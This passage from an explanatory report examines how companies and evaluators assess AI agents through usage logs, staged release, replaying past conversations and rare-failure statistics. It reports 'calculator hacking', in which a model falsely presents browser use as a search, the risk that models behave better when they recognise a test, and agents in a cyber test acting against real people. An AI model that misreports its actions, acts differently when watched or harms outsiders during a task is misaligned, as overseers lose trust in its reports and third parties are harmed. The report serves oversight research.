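METR also has conflicts of interest, though much weaker ones. It takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to see internal data. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day as the assessment, suggests that this dependence hasn't kept it from disagreeing in public.

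The assessment also does not show whether agents finish the long jobs customers give them. Its index covers tasks with easily verified answers, which METR warns could exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is.

### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a published number than the company set out to tell them. In July 2026, Kwa tried this with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The simplest version of the model is

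research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, so eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^β. If β is 50%, the uplift is about 2.8, the figure given earlier.

This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They would spend less time coding if extra code were of little use without more of their other work, and more if code could replace that work. Kwa calculated what would have to be true in each case for code output to rise exactly eightfold.

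| How well code can replace other work | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. Extra code is worth much more in the last row than in the first, but AI must have sped up coding much less, so researchers gain far less time for everything else. The estimate is this stable at eightfold only by coincidence, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

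The estimate is much more sensitive to β. In the simplest version, the uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it.

The model also treats every line as equally useful. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also adjusting for wordier AI code, using the uncertain figure from METR's early-2025 trial. Researchers may also write code they barely need, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies, or do more coding because it has become fun.

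Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an informal impression that the newer models aren't much wordier. Kwa estimates an overall uplift of about 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

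A company's progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity does. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, close to what METR later estimated from inside the company. This agreement only weakly supports Kwa's method, because under the same formula METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with any uplift from about 1.6 to 7.4.

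Anthropic could narrow this range considerably with data it has or could easily collect. Kwa suggests measuring how researchers divide their time and how much useful functionality their code adds, instead of counting lines of code.

### What a minimum disclosure would contain

Proposals for disclosure have mostly concerned AI's effect on research inside the companies. In 2025, METR urged the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Readers can't judge any of these unless the company publishes the questions and the number of people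 who answered.

The same principle applies to usage studies. The following would be enough for an outsider to test the most likely alternative explanations for a claim about long tasks.

| What the company publishes | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Users, sessions and requests in each period, by model | Whether heavier use or a new model explains a trend |
| Sessions by estimated human time and outcome, including abandoned and unclear ones | Whether success falls as tasks get longer |
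| The judge's prompt and its error rates at each task length | How far the judge's mistakes could change the result |
| Sampling rules, exclusions and minimum group sizes | Which kinds of work are missing |
| Dates of changes to default settings and usage limits | Whether the product changed rather than the agent |

Companies could go further and release a random sample of sessions in TraceLab's format, with message lengths, token counts and times but no text. Outsiders could then recalculate turn lengths and the number of requests per user, but they still couldn't judge whether the agent had succeeded. Companies would also have to make the times less precise so that nobody could match a session to a public commit.

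Someone independent also has to confirm that the published totals match the logs. Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR, announced in October 2026, is a possible model. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware and access to internal systems. They may publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of details such as customer data and model architecture. An evaluator with similar rights over usage data could draw its own random sample of sessions, rerun the judge and report any discrepancy.

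McCandlish's argument for secrecy is much weaker here. Publishing a table of sessions by length and outcome might embarrass a company whose agents often fail, but competitors wouldn't learn from it how to train better agents.

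## What are the risks of learning about an agent only after its release?

Even complete, independently checked usage records would only describe agents that people already use. If real use is the main test of an agent, its failures are discovered by its users and by people who never chose to use it. In the invoice example, the shop would charge its customers the wrong tax after a faulty repair.

Users can probably undo most of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But long tasks involve many tool calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would include at least one that was. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

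### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose people start 1,000 very long sessions a day with a new agent, and one session in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, such as the loss of a company's customer records. On average, the first failure will come after about 100 days. There is a 26% chance of it happening in the first 30 days and a 5% chance that it still hasn't happened after 300 days.

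An analyst who has seen no failures doesn't know the true rate and has to ask how high it could be. If the rate is p, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Sessions without a failure | Days needed at 1,000 sessions a day | Upper bound on the failure rate |
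|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 1 in 100,000 |

Tasks built for testing give much weaker evidence that serious failures are rare. An agent that got through all 228 tasks in METR's January suite without a serious failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 76. But collecting the 300,000 sessions would take 300 days, which is a long time to wait for evidence about one model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within about three months of Opus 4.5, so many users would have switched models long before then.

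Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also recommends it for some side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. The guidance advises against estimating how common these side effects are from the rate of spontaneous reports. Complaints about agents are also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because many users never complain and failures can look rarer than they are. The rule can err in the other direction when a trial is small, making a side effect look more common than it is.

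A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a company detects only one in five serious failures, the upper bound rises to about 15 ÷ n, and 300,000 sessions with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. Some failures also take months to appear, such as a damaged backup that goes unnoticed until someone needs it.

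In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from a small test by estimating the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measured how quickly the highest of these probabilities, p, rises as the number of prompts grows. In their model, −ln p falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts.

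For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability p of 0.01% of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the probability is about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

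That is imprecise, but a conventional test of 900 prompts might have found no harmful answers. The method is harder to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but estimating the probability that a long run ends badly would require many repeated runs. At $100 of computing per run, a thousand runs would cost $100,000.

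### What ordinary use doesn't reveal

Logs can't show an ability that safeguards block or that nobody requests, no matter how many sessions they contain. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, is an example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

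AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated the network in all 12 attempts. By the same reasoning as for rare failures, its true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%. Twelve test runs therefore established an ability that might never appear in millions of ordinary sessions.

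AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on general release for two weeks when the result came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. If those safeguards work, the public logs contain refusals on tasks the model completed in the test, and an analyst can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have completed them.

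Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the test network, which was small and unlike most companies' systems, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

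The centre also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach similar abilities during 2027. Their developers receive no logs from copies on other people's computers and can't withdraw those copies if a problem appears, so tests before release are by far their best chance to find a dangerous ability.

Ordinary use is also unlikely to expose weaknesses that only a skilled attacker would look for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The specialists' demonstration attack worked about half the time. They had early access to the agent but attacked the released version, so deliberate testing remains useful after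 release.

Testing can put outsiders at risk too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 instances across 122 attempts. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

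### What only real users reveal

Anthropic argues that no test before release can fully show how an agent will behave, because users and the product also shape its behaviour. Testers can choose a task and a permission setting, but they can't know in advance what people will delegate once they trust the agent, or how carefully they will check its work.

Behaviour can also change after release even when the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation may not have come from users. Whatever the cause, a rate measured on the day of release would soon have been out of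 date.

Companies can look for failures they didn't think to test for by searching for signs of unhappy users. OpenAI has models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then check whether a mistake by ChatGPT could explain it. The company groups the results to find common problems. This method is less promising for agents, because a user who is away during a two-hour run doesn't react to anything until it ends.

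The developer of a model may never learn about harm caused by agents that other companies build with it. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work before it takes effect, so it may mistake a harmless action in the logs for a dangerous one, or overlook a routine action that does damage only the customer sees.

### Release to staff and selected customers

A company can limit the harm from early failures by giving a new agent to its own staff first. Staff can report problems directly, and the company may spot trends early, as Anthropic did when it found that its employees were intervening less often.

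But a company has too few employees to find rare failures. If 1,000 of them each ran three long sessions a day for 20 working days without a serious failure, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would be 1 in 20,000 sessions. Staff also know the agent's weaknesses better than most customers do. Internal use is also risky because a company's agents may have access to its code and confidential data. Williams and colleagues consider it essential to assess a model before staff start using it, especially for behaviour that goes against its users' intentions.

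A staged release gives a limited group of outsiders access first. Suppose the agent from the earlier example goes to a tenth of its eventual users for 30 days, which produces 3,000 sessions. If one session in 1,000 fails badly, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The expected number is three, compared with 30 in a full release over the same period. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance of seeing a failure is only 3%, so a staged release is likely to miss very rare failures.

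Companies have recently released models in stages mainly because of what the models can do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions for vetted defenders in August, days after announcing a delay to Astra. In April, Axios reported that Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and that only some US government agencies had access.

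Vetted users with fewer restrictions can provide evidence that ordinary logs lack, because they can ask for work that the public version refuses. But they are a highly unusual sample, so their experience is weak evidence of how an agent handles ordinary work such as a shop's invoices. These cases also don't show how many failures companies caught in the early stages of release, so there is stronger evidence that companies use staged release than that it works.

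### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Companies can also test an unreleased model on requests that people made to its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, strips out identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Model judges then check the new replies for misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with misbehaviour is the forecast for the released model. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by repeating the measurement on real conversations.

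The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if 10 in 100,000 real replies misbehaved, it would have predicted 15 or about 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13.

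Replay did less well against the simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better overall on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, replay was more accurate for 8. Forecasts are most useful for kinds whose rates will change, but nobody knows before release which those are.

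Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI can try to fix. In a retrospective check, replay would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

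A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Replay reduces this risk because models rarely recognise it as a test. When asked to classify its own past conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those in conventional test sets.

Replay can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

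Outsiders can also use replay, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues tried it on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI points out that chats people volunteered to share may not represent more sensitive uses.

### Why agents are harder to replay

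In a conversation, the user's earlier messages are usually enough for the new model to reply, but an agent's next step often depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original session. If the invoice session were replayed with a new model, the model might query the shop's order database, which the old one never opened, so the log would contain no result for that query. OpenAI could let the new model act on the live system, but the model could then cause the harm that the replay is supposed to predict.

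Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI staff, chosen from runs for which the company still had the full state of the code. The imitating model had access to the original run and a copy of the code from that time, where it could execute commands that didn't need a network. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and had read-only access to network services.

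To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the additional information, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulation had all of it. When GPT-5.4 repeated its earlier work in the simulation, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. OpenAI then simulated the internal release of GPT-5.5 and found more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories.

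These results are encouraging, but the model that imitated the tools and the one that checked the runs were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The original run also becomes less helpful when the new model takes a different approach, which is more likely on long tasks. If each simulated tool result had a 99% chance of being right, a run with 300 tool calls would have a 5% chance of being error-free. Many errors would be harmless, but one wrong test result could completely change what the agent does next.

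OpenAI used these replays to measure misbehaviour, not whether the agent finished the job. The company could check whether a self-contained repair succeeded by running the tests on the copied code, but this wouldn't work for tasks whose success depends on how a customer or a live service responds.

### How safety frameworks divide the work

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets thresholds based on what a model can do. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines the "Critical" level roughly as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Only deliberate tests can show whether a model has reached this level, because ordinary users seldom ask for such work and safeguards should stop those who do.

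The framework also allows OpenAI to act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI couldn't tell from preliminary tests whether Astra had reached the Critical level, so it expanded its testing of safeguards and security. SecurityWeek reports that the classification required additional safeguards before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra then refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

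After release, usage data can show whether those safeguards hold up against real users, who may try methods that testers didn't think of. It can also show whether forecasts of common misbehaviour were right. A serious incident would be good evidence that a model is more dangerous than the tests suggested. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the safeguards may be preventing them. A company therefore shouldn't lower a capability rating on that basis.

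Anthropic recommends that developers invest in monitoring agents after release, but it opposes rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It thinks such rules would slow users down without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary.

Usage data has a larger role in Anthropic's threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Staff often do this research with unreleased models, so records of their use can provide evidence before any customer has access. Monitoring for this risk has to begin when staff start using a model, because the model can speed up research before its release.
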